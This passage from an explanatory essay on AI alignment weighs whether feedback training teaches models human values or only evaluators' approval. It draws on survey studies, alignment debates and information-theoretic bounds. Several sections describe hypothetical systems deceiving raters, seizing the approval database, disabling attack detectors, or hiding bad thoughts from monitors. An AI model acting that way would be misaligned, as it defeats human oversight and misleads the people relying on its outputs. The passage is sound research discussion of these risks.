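But the right concept has to be among the candidates, and the comparisons have to distinguish it from the others. If two of the 1,000 concepts agree on every case the evaluators see, nine bits will narrow the field to those two, but more comparisons of the same kind can't provide the tenth bit needed to choose between them. The self-driving car that had never encountered a stray dog had this problem.

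### How well models predict moral judgements

*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) tested how well 20 models released between 2020 and 2025 could predict people's values, as measured by two surveys. In the World Values Survey, people in 55 countries rated 19 kinds of conduct from never to always justifiable. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, people in 39 countries said whether each of eight kinds of conduct was morally acceptable. For each country and topic, the model recalled the local norms, reasoned about whether people there would accept the behaviour, and gave a score from −1 to 1. The researchers averaged five such scores and compared the result with the country's average survey answer.

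Mohammadi and colleagues measured the match with a correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. On the World Values Survey, Claude 3 Opus scored 0.90 and GPT-4o scored 0.89. The lowest of the 20 models, o1-mini, scored 0.67. It was built for reasoning, so skill at reasoning and knowledge of local morals don't seem to go together reliably. The researchers cite earlier work in which GPT-3 scored about 0.35 to 0.41 on the same survey, though with different prompts.

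The results also depended on how the researchers extracted the knowledge. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.90 when asked to reason first, but 0.82 when they instead used the probability it gave to sentences calling a practice right or wrong in a given country. All 20 models did worse with the second method on both surveys. A model may therefore have knowledge about values that some ways of using it don't reveal.

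Averaged across models, the correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the others. Squared, these figures mean that the scores account for about two thirds of the variation in people's answers in the West and little more than a third elsewhere. The match was weakest in Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) also found no model that did well in every country, and *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same Western advantage with moral questionnaires.

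Even the best scores need some discounting. A model can get a high correlation partly by predicting that people condemn theft more than divorce, which they do nearly everywhere. It could also be too lenient on every topic without lowering its correlation. Both surveys were public before developers trained most of the models, so some models' training data may have included the results. None of the 20 models dates from 2026, and newer ones may do better.

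Models match human moral judgements less reliably in new or difficult cases. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) recounts that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. But when researchers slightly reworded such scenarios, people's judgements changed while the models' largely did not. The literature review in *StereoTales* (2026) finds that models track the typical human judgement, but that the match depends on how the researcher phrases the question and breaks down on ambiguous dilemmas, where a developer would most want the model's help.

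Models can also identify what most people prefer but misjudge how strongly they prefer it. The Moral Machine experiment asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), larger models agree closely with the overall preferences but give near-certain answers where people are divided. Their agreement also varies with the language of the prompt. Training a model specifically on moral judgements doesn't automatically solve the problem of whose morals it learns. Delphi, a model built to make such judgements, was trained on 1.75 million human judgements, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States.

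This evidence suggests that models know a great deal about what people commonly approve of, especially in the West. It is weaker evidence that they represent intended values, because a model could match every survey answer by representing only what people say when asked.

### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Critics often reply that a system can know what people value without caring about it. Nate Soares of MIRI makes this objection in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), a response to an essay he had only skimmed. He says nobody disputed that AI would be able to work out what people want, and that the hard part is getting it to care. His example is that people invented birth control even though they understand that sex evolved because it leads to reproduction.

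In another of Soares's examples, an AI system learns to think like a person without necessarily acquiring that person's motives. Developers train it on a detailed record of how the mathematician John von Neumann thought. It might learn his habits so well that it reasons, as he might have in its place, that it isn't human and should find out what it wants before helping anybody.

*Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control* explains how training could leave such a gap. A capable system with an unrelated goal might realise that high scores serve that goal, and would then score as well as a system that shared its evaluators' values. Training would make it better at scoring well without changing its goal.

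Pope replied that Soares had missed the point of his and Belrose's argument, which was about the order in which a system learns things and how readily it bases its decisions on them. They argued that if human values are easy both to learn and to connect to decisions, a system will become aligned before it is capable enough to destroy civilisation. Critics accept that a system would learn human values early, but doubt that the effects would last, because later training may replace the mechanisms that first produced good behaviour with ones that have different goals.

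Barnett argues that MIRI's researchers used to treat specifying values and getting a system to pursue them as two hard problems, and that language models have made the first much easier. He never claimed that GPT-4 cared about human value. A year later, he restated his case in terms of behavior. Language models usually do what their users mean instead of following the literal wording to an absurd extreme. That takes more than knowledge, so training must have connected at least some of what the models know to what they do.

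Barnett's observation answers part of the objection by giving evidence that models use what they know about human values, but that evidence comes from ordinary requests that resemble the training data. Soares expects a system's motives to diverge from people's values when its abilities and opportunities change, and good behavior before then can't rule this out. Pope's reply would be stronger if someone showed that values learned early persist through large amounts of later training, including training that rewards something else.

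### Selecting the evaluator's approval by mistake

Feedback could also connect behaviour to the wrong concept. A model that predicts people well presumably represents both what is good for a patient and what the patient will approve of. In the painkiller example, the patient on warfarin approves of the answer recommending ibuprofen, so the feedback fits what the evaluator will approve of rather than what is good for the patient.

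Wentworth raises this problem himself. His hope depends on feedback that is good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the system to work out how people produced it, and he says there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions. A reader objected that a predictive model would also have concepts for what various groups say about values, and that each of these would probably fit the feedback better than the values themselves. Wentworth agreed and said this was why he expected the approach to fail.

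A simple calculation illustrates why a strong initial leaning towards human values may not survive a large amount of slightly wrong feedback. Suppose the model starts with "what is good" 1,000 times as probable as "what the evaluator will approve", and each concept allows a 10% chance that the evaluator picks the wrong answer by mistake. Each time the two concepts disagree and the evaluator picks the answer favoured by the approval concept, the odds shift towards that concept by a factor of 0.9/0.1, or 9. Three such choices shift the odds by a factor of 729 and four by 6,561, so four are enough to overturn the initial leaning. If these choices make up 1% of comparisons, four will turn up in about 400. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons to train a simulated robot. Neural networks don't literally carry out this calculation, so the numbers are only illustrative.

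One reply is to stop giving feedback early, once it has selected roughly the right concept. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher commenting on Byrnes's post, allows that this could work but wants better evidence that the system would by then be robustly enough aligned. He also doubts that a model would learn human values much more easily than the alternatives, because to a model that knows it is in training, "the person pressed the thumbs-up button" may be as simple a concept as "the person was happy". Stopping early also conflicts with the Pong result, in which people had to keep giving feedback because the system's behaviour kept changing.

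Developers might instead remove the model's concepts of what people say about values during training, so that feedback could not select them. The reader who proposed this to Wentworth did not expect it to work. Developers would have to find those concepts and remove them without damaging the closely related knowledge of what people value. They could more directly choose comparisons where what people approve of differs from what they value, and ask evaluators who have the missing facts. A doctor who knew about the warfarin would reject the ibuprofen, and one such answer would be evidence that the feedback does not reward "what an uninformed patient approves". This removes the conflict only in cases where someone has the missing facts.

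### Whether a prediction could replace the people

If a model can predict people's judgements, developers may eventually have little reason to ask for them. Sophie Bridgers, Rishub Jain and colleagues, who study how people and AI can oversee AI together, argued in a post on human–AI complementarity that people will probably have to keep giving input. They reasoned that values change and that people are by definition more accurate than AI about what they value. They also thought an AI system was unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them.

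A critic replied that people's answers are poor evidence on hard questions, because they vary with context and people sometimes reject them on reflection. The critic also expected future AI to be able to predict how people would behave in new situations.

Bridgers and her colleagues then clarified what they meant by "definition": something is a human value only if people hold it, and an action that nobody would endorse under the best conditions is not aligned with human values. People can still misreport their values when they are tired, hurried or badly informed. Bridgers and her colleagues suggested that selected people deliberate over a series of questions, that an AI system draft a constitution from their answers, and that the group then criticise the draft. The system could point out contradictions in the criticisms.

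The critic accepted that people are the source of information about human values, but doubted that better deliberation would make them consistent, because their conclusions depend on what they have read and how the arguments were framed. The critic would rather have AI learn an account of values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement. Even a committee reviewing an AI system's proposal is a physical system, so a good enough model could predict its verdict and use that as feedback without the committee meeting. The critic added that a real committee is more exposed to manipulation than a prediction inside the system.

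Bridgers and her colleagues asked how anyone would know that AI had learned such an account, or that its predictions were accurate. Somebody would have to check, and keep checking in case people's values changed or the system behaved differently after release. They agreed that people could give less input if the checks went well.

By the end, the two sides disagreed mainly about how much checking a good predictor would need, and an experiment could address this. A model would record its predictions of a committee's verdicts on new and contested cases before the committee met. A second committee, drawn from the same population, would judge the same cases separately. The results would support the critic if the model's predictions matched the first committee's verdicts at least as closely as the second committee's verdicts did, and if this held for years and in countries where models now do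 badly. If the model's errors grew as the cases became less familiar or as opinions changed, the results would favour Bridgers and her colleagues.

A good result would not show that feedback had selected the right concept, because a model that perfectly predicts evaluators' judgments also predicts their mistakes. To test that, researchers could give a model a small amount of feedback and then present cases in which evaluators first approve of one answer but endorse another once they have the missing facts. If the model chose the answer they later endorsed, without having seen feedback on similar cases, that would support the view that a little feedback can select human values. If it chose the answer they first approved, and did so more often as the feedback increased, the feedback would have selected approval instead.

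## The view that feedback teaches approval instead of values

Pessimists expect feedback to select for what evaluators approve of, and expect more feedback to make matters worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave a short version of the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. In point 20, he writes that the people who rate AI systems can be manipulated and make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". He says that a system that learned their ratings perfectly and maximised them would kill the raters.

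The argument starts from four premises:

1. Evaluators make mistakes about what they value.
2. Their mistakes follow patterns, so a system can learn to predict them.
3. A capable learner fits these patterns along with the values, because that predicts the evaluators' judgements best.
4. Training then favours outputs that win more approval than they deserve.

These premises are not equally secure, and even together they don't get as far as anybody's death.

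### Testing the premises

Hardly anyone disputes that evaluators make mistakes. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023) is a written conversation about point 20 between Eli Tyre, who finds the point puzzling, and John Wentworth, who had earlier made the case for alignment by default. Wentworth gives everyday examples of mistaken judgments. At a theme park, queues take up 95% of his time but only about 30% of what he remembers. He also recalls research finding that a long commute affects people's happiness more than they expect, while a crippling injury affects it less. A person's rating of a day out or a job therefore depends on when they give it. These examples don't show how often people misjudge an AI system's answers. The argument has little force for tasks like checking a short sum, where people may hardly ever be wrong.

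Random mistakes do limited harm because they tend to cancel out. Irritability from hunger, one of Wentworth's examples, strikes different evaluators at different times, so much of its effect should average out. But when most people share a mistake, adding evaluators makes the wrong result more likely. If 60% of people would choose the worse of two answers, a majority of 11 randomly chosen evaluators will choose it about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. A commenter on the conversation gives the example of asking people how much society should spend to save one child from leukaemia. Most will say there is no limit, though unlimited spending on one child would leave nothing for anyone else. The commenter blames social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Evaluators make both kinds of mistake, and the pessimists' argument depends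 on the shared ones.

A reward model fits evaluators' shared mistakes as if they were preferences, because doing so lowers the penalty used in fitting it. Suppose that 60% of evaluators choose the worse answer on one kind of question. A reward model that reflected only their values, with an allowance for slips, might give that choice a probability of 10%. Its average penalty on such questions would be 1.42. A reward model that had also learned the mistake would give the choice a probability of 60%, and its average penalty would be 0.67, so fitting moves the model towards the mistake. The model may still not learn mistakes that rarely appear in the data or that are too intricate for it to represent.

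Tyre himself describes how training would favour undeserved approval. Some early outputs misrepresent things by accident. Evaluators mark down the misrepresentations they catch and reward the ones they miss, so over many rounds the system gets better at producing misrepresentations that people can't spot. He considered having people rate a fixed collection of stories and news reports instead, which the system could not influence. But developers would use those ratings to build a reward model, and a system trained on it would exploit its mistakes as it would have exploited people's. The pressure towards undeserved approval is weak if evaluators catch nearly every bad output, or if good work is easier to produce than a convincing imitation. Experiments on whether trained models mislead their evaluators are needed to find out how often either condition holds.

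### Why a biased rating should be fatal

Tyre accepted that ratings would be biased but didn't see why this would kill anyone. If a reward model is wrong in some places, he reasoned, people should lose some value there. Wentworth replied that "bias" suggests data that are slightly off. A rough approximation would be good enough if it were roughly right everywhere, he said, but in many situations ratings are very far from what people want.

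Tyre then imagined giving a powerful AI system a trillion examples of happy situations, such as picnics and films with friends, along with near misses such as going camping and hating it. With that many examples, the system's concept of happiness might have no important gaps. The system might prefer people to live as computer simulations, which Tyre wouldn't mind, but it would not fill the world with figures that act out fun and feel nothing.

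Wentworth agreed that the system would probably have a good concept of happiness, even without labelled examples. But he expected training to make it pursue high ratings instead of happiness, because that scores higher whenever the two differ. After release, the system could do much more to raise its ratings. It might arrange the world to look right in the few snapshots a rater would see, lock the raters into mechanical suits that press the approval button, or take over the database and fill it with approvals.

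Tyre objected that developers would surely punish a system for trapping raters in simulated tests. Wentworth answered that a system which understood its training would leave the simulated raters alone, because trapping them would earn it low ratings from the real ones. Outside the simulation, the same reasoning would lead it to trap the real raters, because doing so would produce excellent ratings. The system wouldn't need to plan ahead or intend any deception during training.

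Tyre noticed that his hopes required the system to generalise, but not too far. It has to learn from examples of stabbing, shooting and freezing people that it shouldn't violate anyone's body, or it will find a method that nobody thought to forbid. If it generalises further, it may replace these lessons with the single rule that best predicts them, which is to do whatever the rating process rewards. He thought the simpler moral lesson might form earlier in training and keep some influence. By the end, he believed he understood Wentworth's argument and was inclined to accept it, though he expected very capable systems to surprise everyone.

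### The informed oversight problem

Wentworth's argument assumes that raters don't know everything. He agreed that the problem would largely go away if they did, and said it might go away even if they knew only what the system knew. Paul Christiano had already recognised that his plan for approval-directed machines needed raters who knew everything the system knew. He calls the task of meeting this condition informed oversight.

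The Arbital entry *Informed oversight* states the problem formally. A strong overseer B judges a weaker system A, which produces an output y and receives the reward B(y). The output's true value to the overseer is U(y). If B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, the system does best by trying to produce what the overseer values. "Efficient" means, roughly, that the system can't predict which outputs the overseer will overrate. If it can predict them, it will get more reward by producing them. The overseer's estimate may be inefficient even if the overseer is more intelligent, because the system may have a particular piece of information that the overseer lacks.

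In Christiano's original example, an overseer wants new art but cannot tell it from plagiarism. The system can paint something new or copy an obscure picture from its training data, and it may have information about which it did. The overseer sees only the result, and would have to compare it with all of the training data to rule out copying.

Suppose the overseer would rate the system's own picture at 0.6 and a copied one at 0.9 if sure that both were original, but a copy is worth nothing to the overseer. If the overseer suspects that 5% of pictures are copies, it will rate the original at 0.57 and the copy at 0.855, so training strengthens copying. If the overseer later raises that estimate to 50%, the ratings fall to 0.30 and 0.45, and the copy still scores higher. General suspicion lowers both ratings by the same proportion because the overseer can't tell which pictures are copies. Being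 more suspicious of better pictures would deter some copying, but would also penalize the system for learning to paint well.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, said he had never understood why original art mattered and asked for an example with higher stakes. In Christiano's example, a person has an AI system protect a computer network and rewards it whenever the network appears not to have been attacked. The system looks for actions that will lead the person to conclude there was no attack, such as disabling whatever would have revealed one.

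### Asking for explanations and refusing what is unclear

Dai proposed two remedies. The overseer could give a low rating to any action it didn't understand, or could ask the system to explain each action and use the explanation as a hint.

The plagiarist could explain its picture by describing the sketches it made and the light it wanted to capture. If the overseer can't check this story, a true account gets no more reward than an invented one. Christiano gave two reasons why explanations would not be enough. First, the overseer sometimes needs a hint that an action is bad, and a system seeking approval has no reason to give one. Another system could argue against it, but someone would have to show that such debates favour the truth. Second, a system may know something because of complicated patterns in its training data, and there might be no way to convey it in a hint short enough to be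 useful.

Looking at the system's thoughts instead of its explanations would help only while those thoughts remained informative. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky warns that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly improves the thoughts and partly makes bad ones harder to detect.

Rejecting every action with unclear reasons would stop some bad actions, but it would also rule out good ones that people can't understand, such as AlphaGo's move 37. Dai had expected that a stronger overseer could approve such actions later. Christiano replied that by then there would be more sophisticated actions available whose reasons were even harder to discover, so the overseer might never catch up. Developers who accepted this limit would be competing with others who did not.

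Dai then asked why the overseer couldn't just observe that an action worked. Christiano said that accepting "well it worked, didn't it?" as an argument brings back the original problem, because the system may know why the result only looked good. He also doubted that an overseer could separate the actions it understood from the rest, since it would understand only some of the consequences of any real action.

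Dai next suggested that the overseer ask how much it would approve of the action if the idea had been its own. The overseer might approve something with hidden bad effects, but people run that risk with their own decisions. Christiano thought the cases differed, because someone who works out a sophisticated plan usually knows why it should work, whereas someone who receives it from a search for high ratings does not. Dai pointed out that people often act because similar things have worked before. For example, a network administrator with a faulty attack detector might repeat whatever happened to silence it.

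Dai's example shows that the danger isn't unique to AI, but a system searching for approval would reach such an action far more often than a person would by accident. He has also described a worse version, in which the system is thinking about something unrelated to its overseer and its line of thought happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. Training strengthens that line of thought because it scores well. Searching the system's thoughts for a plan of attack wouldn't reveal the problem, because the system never made such a plan.

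### How much each conclusion requires

The mildest pessimistic conclusion is that feedback leaves some error in what a system learns. This follows whenever evaluators share mistakes and the system learns those mistakes, regardless of what the system wants or how powerful it is. It would hold even for a reward model that was never used to train anything.

The pessimists' conclusion that the error grows as training continues also requires that training favour undeserved approval. The system has to keep finding outputs that earn such approval faster than evaluators correct their mistakes. Even then, the outputs may improve. Suppose merit and the evaluators' error are independent, each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and approval is their sum. The most approved of 100 outputs has an average merit and an average error of about 1.8 each. For the most approved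 of 10,000, both averages are about 50% higher, at 2.7.

The result changes if the evaluators have a rare but serious blind spot. Suppose they judge merit accurately except that one output in a million is worthless and gets an approval score of 100. The most approved of 100 outputs has an average merit of about 2.5 and only a 0.01% chance of being worthless. With ten million outputs, that chance rises above 99.99%, so selecting from more outputs eliminates nearly all the merit.

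A commenter on *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* argued against Wentworth that unlimited selection on a flawed measure can still yield unlimited value, depending on how likely extreme errors are compared with extreme merit. The commenter had proved this with Drake Thomas. Another commenter objected to treating approval as merit plus an independent error, because approval and merit may be almost unrelated in new situations. The first commenter conceded that independence was probably the weakest assumption, but thought that training a measure to track merit should create a real connection between the two.

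Catastrophe requires much more than this. There must be disastrous actions that evaluators would rate highly, and the system must be able to carry them out. It must also pursue ratings in situations unlike its training, and people must be unable to stop it in time. Yudkowsky argues for most of this elsewhere in his list. One way to get a high rating is to deceive, corrupt or replace the people who give it. When a system has a false belief, its predictions fail and training corrects it, but nothing comparable corrects values that fit the training cases and go wrong elsewhere. He therefore expects abilities to carry over to new situations better than values. He also thinks people would get no second attempt with a system powerful enough to kill them.

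But Yudkowsky does not expect training on ratings to produce a system that pursues ratings. Elsewhere in the list he says that even training a system hard on an exact score doesn't reliably make that score its goal, and his evidence, like Soares's, comes from human evolution. Point 20 therefore describes only what would happen if a system did learn to maximise ratings. Wentworth says the same, and adds that point 20 alone doesn't rule out a system successfully learning happiness from labelled examples. Evidence that reward models learn evaluators' mistakes supports the mildest conclusion much more than the fatal one.

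### Turner's reply

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that rewarding a system does not necessarily make it want the reward. He writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into a system. If developers reward a robot for picking up rubbish, training strengthens the computations that led it to recognise rubbish, look for it and put it away. The robot may end up with tidying habits and no interest in reward. Turner concludes that systems trained this way will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He adds that reward doesn't measure how good an outcome is, so nobody can infer a system's values from the reward used to train it.

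On this account, a system trained on approval would be unlikely to lock its raters into suits, but mistaken rewards would still give it bad habits. If patients reward confident answers, training will strengthen whatever makes the system sound confident, and the patient on warfarin will still get the ibuprofen. Turner's argument therefore does not refute the two milder conclusions. It removes a step that Wentworth's scenarios need, but it does not rule out catastrophe, because bad habits in a powerful system could also be dangerous.

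How well the reply applies to more capable systems depends on how they think. Wentworth believes that general ability comes largely from planning with a model of the world, and that habits will matter less in systems that plan this way than in people. Tyre wasn't convinced, because GPT-4 seemed to him fairly general but probably closer to a set of overlapping rules of thumb than to a planner of that kind. A commenter on their conversation finds Turner persuasive about systems trained like ChatGPT, by imitation and feedback on individual actions, but not about systems that learn more like a brain.

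Tyre takes some comfort from human evolution. It failed to make people pursue the spread of their genes, he says, but it gave them a concern for status that still guides them through careers their ancestors could not have imagined. He thinks this shows that selection can instil a concept that carries over to new surroundings. But status is largely a matter of what other people think of you, so the example could equally show that a process which only strengthens useful behaviour can produce a lasting wish for approval.

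Developers might avoid both outcomes by building systems that treat ratings as evidence. In the standard theory of reinforcement learning, reward both teaches the system and is its target. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx contrasts this with a theory in which reward is an observation that carries evidence about an underlying value. Such a system would have no reason to press the approval button itself, because a rating it had produced would not be evidence of what people value. It would still need to know when evaluators' ratings are mistaken, and it can't learn that from the ratings alone.

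## How much information about values a judgement carries

A system that treats people's ratings as evidence about their values needs an estimate of how strong that evidence is. Suppose that 2^20 value systems, a little over a million, are equally likely, and that one of them is the evaluators' own. Identifying it takes 20 bits of information, or 20 error-free yes-or-no judgements on questions that each split the remaining candidates in half.

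Evaluators make mistakes, however. If a judgement matches their intended values with probability p, and mistakes are equally likely in either direction, the number of bits it carries is at most

1 + p log2(p) + (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

At p = 0.75 this comes to 1 − 0.31 − 0.50, or 0.19 bits, so the system needs at least 106 judgements. At p = 0.52 it is about 0.0012 bits, and the system needs about 17,000. The information in each judgement falls roughly with the square of the evaluators' edge over a coin toss, so an edge 12.5 times smaller means the system needs more than 160 times as many judgements.

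Both totals are minimums, since they assume questions that split the candidates evenly. If 90% of the candidates predict the same answer, a judgement that is right 75% of the time carries only about 0.07 bits, and reaching 20 bits would take nearly 290 such judgements. REVEALE's theoretical count of ranked pairs was so low partly because it assumed a tester who was always right.

### Close comparisons and hidden differences

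How often evaluators are right depends on what they notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, borrows from rational inattention, a theory in economics in which people ration the effort they spend on gathering information. Xing describes a comparison between two answers with the formula

ℓ = η + β × Δ

Here ℓ is the log odds that the evaluator picks the first answer, so 0 means a 50% chance and 1 means 73%. Δ is how much better the evaluator would judge the first answer to be after taking in everything relevant. β is attention, or how strongly Δ affects the choice. η is a default, a pull towards one answer because of its position, length or format, regardless of its value. The Bradley–Terry formula used in reward models is the special case where β is the same for every comparison and η is zero.

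Two answers about knee exercises might be almost equally good, with a difference Δ of 0.1, and easy to compare, so that β is 1. Two answers about painkillers might differ by 5 because one omits a dangerous interaction, but so few people notice the omission that β is 0.02. In both cases β × Δ is 0.1, and evaluators pick the better answer about 52.5% of the time. Xing calls both comparisons hard, the first because the answers are close and the second because the difference is hidden. A standard reward model assigns both pairs a difference of 0.1, which greatly understates the importance of the dangerous omission. In the more extreme case of the patient on warfarin, who doesn't know about the interaction, β is zero and the friendly tone of the ibuprofen answer determines the choice through η.

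Low attention is expensive. Suppose that one answer is better than another by δ, that defaults are zero, and that the learner knows β but not which answer is better. To be wrong no more than 5% of the time, Xing's result implies that it needs at least

3.24/(β²δ²)

judgements. If δ is 1, that means four judgements when β is 1, 324 when β is 0.1, and 32,400 when β is 0.01. If β is zero, no number is enough. The actual requirement can be a few times higher. With β at 0.08, which makes evaluators right 52% of the time, the formula gives about 500, while a simple majority vote needs about 1,700. Developers who can double evaluators' attention, for instance by giving them more time or the missing facts, therefore gain as much as if they had collected four times as many labels.

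Xing offers the formula as a simplified model that the economic theory motivates but does not strictly imply. The formula also combines attention, effort and skill into a single number, β, so a low β could mean that evaluators were careless or that they couldn't have seen the difference even if they had looked harder.

### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Uneven attention can also make a reward model rank answers wrongly even when most evaluators judge each pair correctly. In Xing's example, answer A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. B and C might be short answers, with an obvious mistake in C, while A is long and hard to compare with either. The table shows this example for one set of attention levels.

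| Pair | True difference | Attention (β) | Evaluators who pick the better answer | Share the fitted reward model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B beats C so visibly that B's score has to be well above C's. A beats C only narrowly, which holds A's score down. No set of scores fits all three pairs exactly, and the best fit puts B above A, so training would favour the second-best answer. Collecting more votes on the same pairs would increase the statistical confidence in this ranking.

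A single score for each answer can reproduce people's choices exactly only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop. In the example, A over B contributes 0.4, B over C contributes 2.0, and C over A contributes −0.4, for a total of 2.0. If attention were equal across pairs, the loop would sum to zero and the ranking would be right. But scores can be bad even when every loop sums to zero. If evaluators consistently prefer long answers, each answer's length adds to its score, so the loops still sum to zero while the reward model learns to score longer answers higher.

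Xing looked for loops that don't close in 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. Xing excluded ties and pairs of models that were rarely compared, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds. Chance alone produces some of this, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best single ranking. Loops averaged 2.5% in those simulations, and fewer than 1% of the simulations reached 4.2%. The votes therefore probably didn't come from a single score for each chatbot.

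The result is weaker evidence about attention, because each vote concerned a particular question, and people with different questions may have favoured different chatbots for good reasons. If one model is better at programming and another at poetry, pooling the votes can create a loop even if everyone judges perfectly. The effect was also small. The best single ranking lost 0.0034 bits per comparison, perhaps 0.0013 after allowing for chance. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence for loops weakened to the edge of statistical significance. Reducing these votes to one score loses little information, but the test could not have detected a bias such as a general preference for longer answers.

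### Whether more labels can help

Cao (2025) argues in the preprint *The Alignment Bottleneck* that collecting more labels can't reduce a system's error below a certain level. Cao models an evaluator as a two-stage channel, who first compresses what they want into a judgement, then expresses the judgement as a rating or comment. The channel's capacity, C, is the most information that can pass through both stages, so the stage with the lower capacity sets the limit.

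The proof considers M possible targets, all equally likely, where a target is what people truly want. Each has a suitable action that costs at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. An action that suits some other target costs at least ε + Δ. The lower bound on the system's average loss then follows in five steps:

1. Before any feedback, the uncertainty about the target is log M.
2. Feedback removes at most C, so at least log M − C remains.
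3. If the system guesses the target wrongly with probability P, the remaining uncertainty is at most log 2 + P log M. The log 2 covers whether the guess is right, and P log M covers which target is correct if it isn't. This is Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory.
4. Putting these together gives log M − C ≤ log 2 + P log M, which rearranges to P ≥ 1 − (C + log 2)/log M.
5. Each wrong guess costs at least ε + Δ, so the average loss is at least

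(ε + Δ)(1 − (C + log 2)/log M)

Cao uses natural logarithms, but the fraction is the same in bits, where log 2 is 1 and log M is 20 for the roughly one million value systems. Let ε be 0 and Δ be 1, so that a wrong guess incurs the maximum loss. If the feedback carries 5 bits, the average loss is at least 1 − 6/20, or 0.7. If the feedback is one judgement that is right 75% of the time, the average loss is at least 0.94. Reducing the average loss to 0.1 would take at least 17 bits.

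This bound does not include the number of labels, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot lower the loss. But the number is absent because the system in the proof receives only one signal about each target. Cao's analysis of training data makes a similar assumption, pairing every sample with a new target. A waiter who hears one word from each of a thousand diners may get better at interpreting that word, but still has only one word from which to work out what the next diner wants.

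People's values, unlike the diners' orders, may stay the same from one question to the next. If n judgements concern the same target and their mistakes are independent, they carry up to n times as much information, and the bound becomes

(ε + Δ)(1 − (nC + log 2)/log M)

If judgements are right 75% of the time, the loss is at least 0.86 after 10 judgements and at least 0.48 after 50. The bound reaches zero, and so no longer rules anything out, after 101 judgements, close to the minimum of 106 calculated above. Xing proves that a bound of this kind, which adds up the information from each label, holds even when the learner chooses its questions based on earlier answers.

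Cao's conclusion holds in narrower conditions. If a patient forms one opinion of a treatment and repeats it in a hundred surveys, the surveys can't contain more information than that opinion did. Surveys of a hundred patients who all lack the same fact can't supply it either. A chatbot may also have to work out what a particular user wants at that moment from only one short message. In these cases, developers need a richer signal or evaluators who know different things.

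Cao also suggests that once useful information has filled the channel, further training fits the evaluators' quirks, and that this may help explain why models flatter people. That could happen, but Cao's bound doesn't show it. The bound on how much a system can learn about its targets grows in proportion to the number of samples, so it doesn't imply a point at which useful information runs out.

### A mistake that labels never reveal

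Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, reaches a similarly bleak conclusion, and the preprint's subtitle is *Why the Gap Always Wins*. It divides the situations a system meets into easy ones, where labels are coin tosses, and hard ones, where they lean one way. In the hard situations, which make up a fraction α of the total, there are two possible worlds that disagree about which action is better. The value at stake is γ. After n labels, Gaikwad's lower bound on the value the system loses is

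(γ/4) exp(−nακ)

where κ measures how much one label from a hard situation helps to distinguish the two worlds. If labels lean by an amount b away from 50%, κ is about 8b² when b is small.

Suppose 5% of situations are hard and labels in them split 60–40, so b is 0.1. The bound is 17% of γ after 100 labels and 0.4% after 1,000. It shrinks exponentially with the number of labels, so the theorem doesn't show that a gap always remains.

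However, the preprint's rule for generating labels does not match what its proof assumes. Under the rule, labels favour the truly better action with probability 0.5 + b in one world and 0.5 − b in the other. Suppose that b = 0.1 and only two actions are possible, with X better in the first world and Y better in the second. In the first world, 60% of labels favour X. In the second, 40% favour Y, so 60% again favour X. The labels are distributed identically in both worlds, so a learner could not work out which world it was in from any number of them. The proof instead assumes that 60% of labels favour X in the first world and 40% in the second. Evaluators are then right more often than not in both worlds, and the only obstacle is noise.

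This affects Gaikwad's proposed remedy, a tool that flags the hard situations. If the labels differ between the worlds, the tool works well. In the example, about 230 labels from flagged situations would reduce the expected loss to 1% of γ. If the labels are identical, the tool can flag situations where evaluators might be mistaken, but the labels can't reveal whether they are, so the choice between X and Y is still a guess. The preprint describes simulations that might have exposed the discrepancy but reports no results from them.

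### Distinguishing values from mistakes

In the version with identical labels, the learner gets plenty of information about which way evaluators lean, but none about whether they are right. It soon knows that they lean 60–40 towards X, and could measure the split to several decimal places. The amount of information in feedback is therefore separate from identifiability, which is whether unlimited feedback of that kind would single out one account of people's values.

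Xing shows that ordinary comparisons don't meet this condition without further assumptions. If defaults can take any value, every set of values fits every set of choices, because η can make up the difference. If defaults are zero but attention can vary, the values must agree with the majority on each pair, but the differences between the values can be any size. A patient panel's votes could then show that it prefers less pain to more speed in a given case, but not how strongly. A larger reward model trained on the same votes would have the same problem. Leon Lang and colleagues proved a related result for evaluators who see only part of what a system does.

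Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made a more general argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe a person's behaviour as the product of a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into action and includes the person's mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both. For any reward function, some planner would turn it into exactly the behaviour observed.

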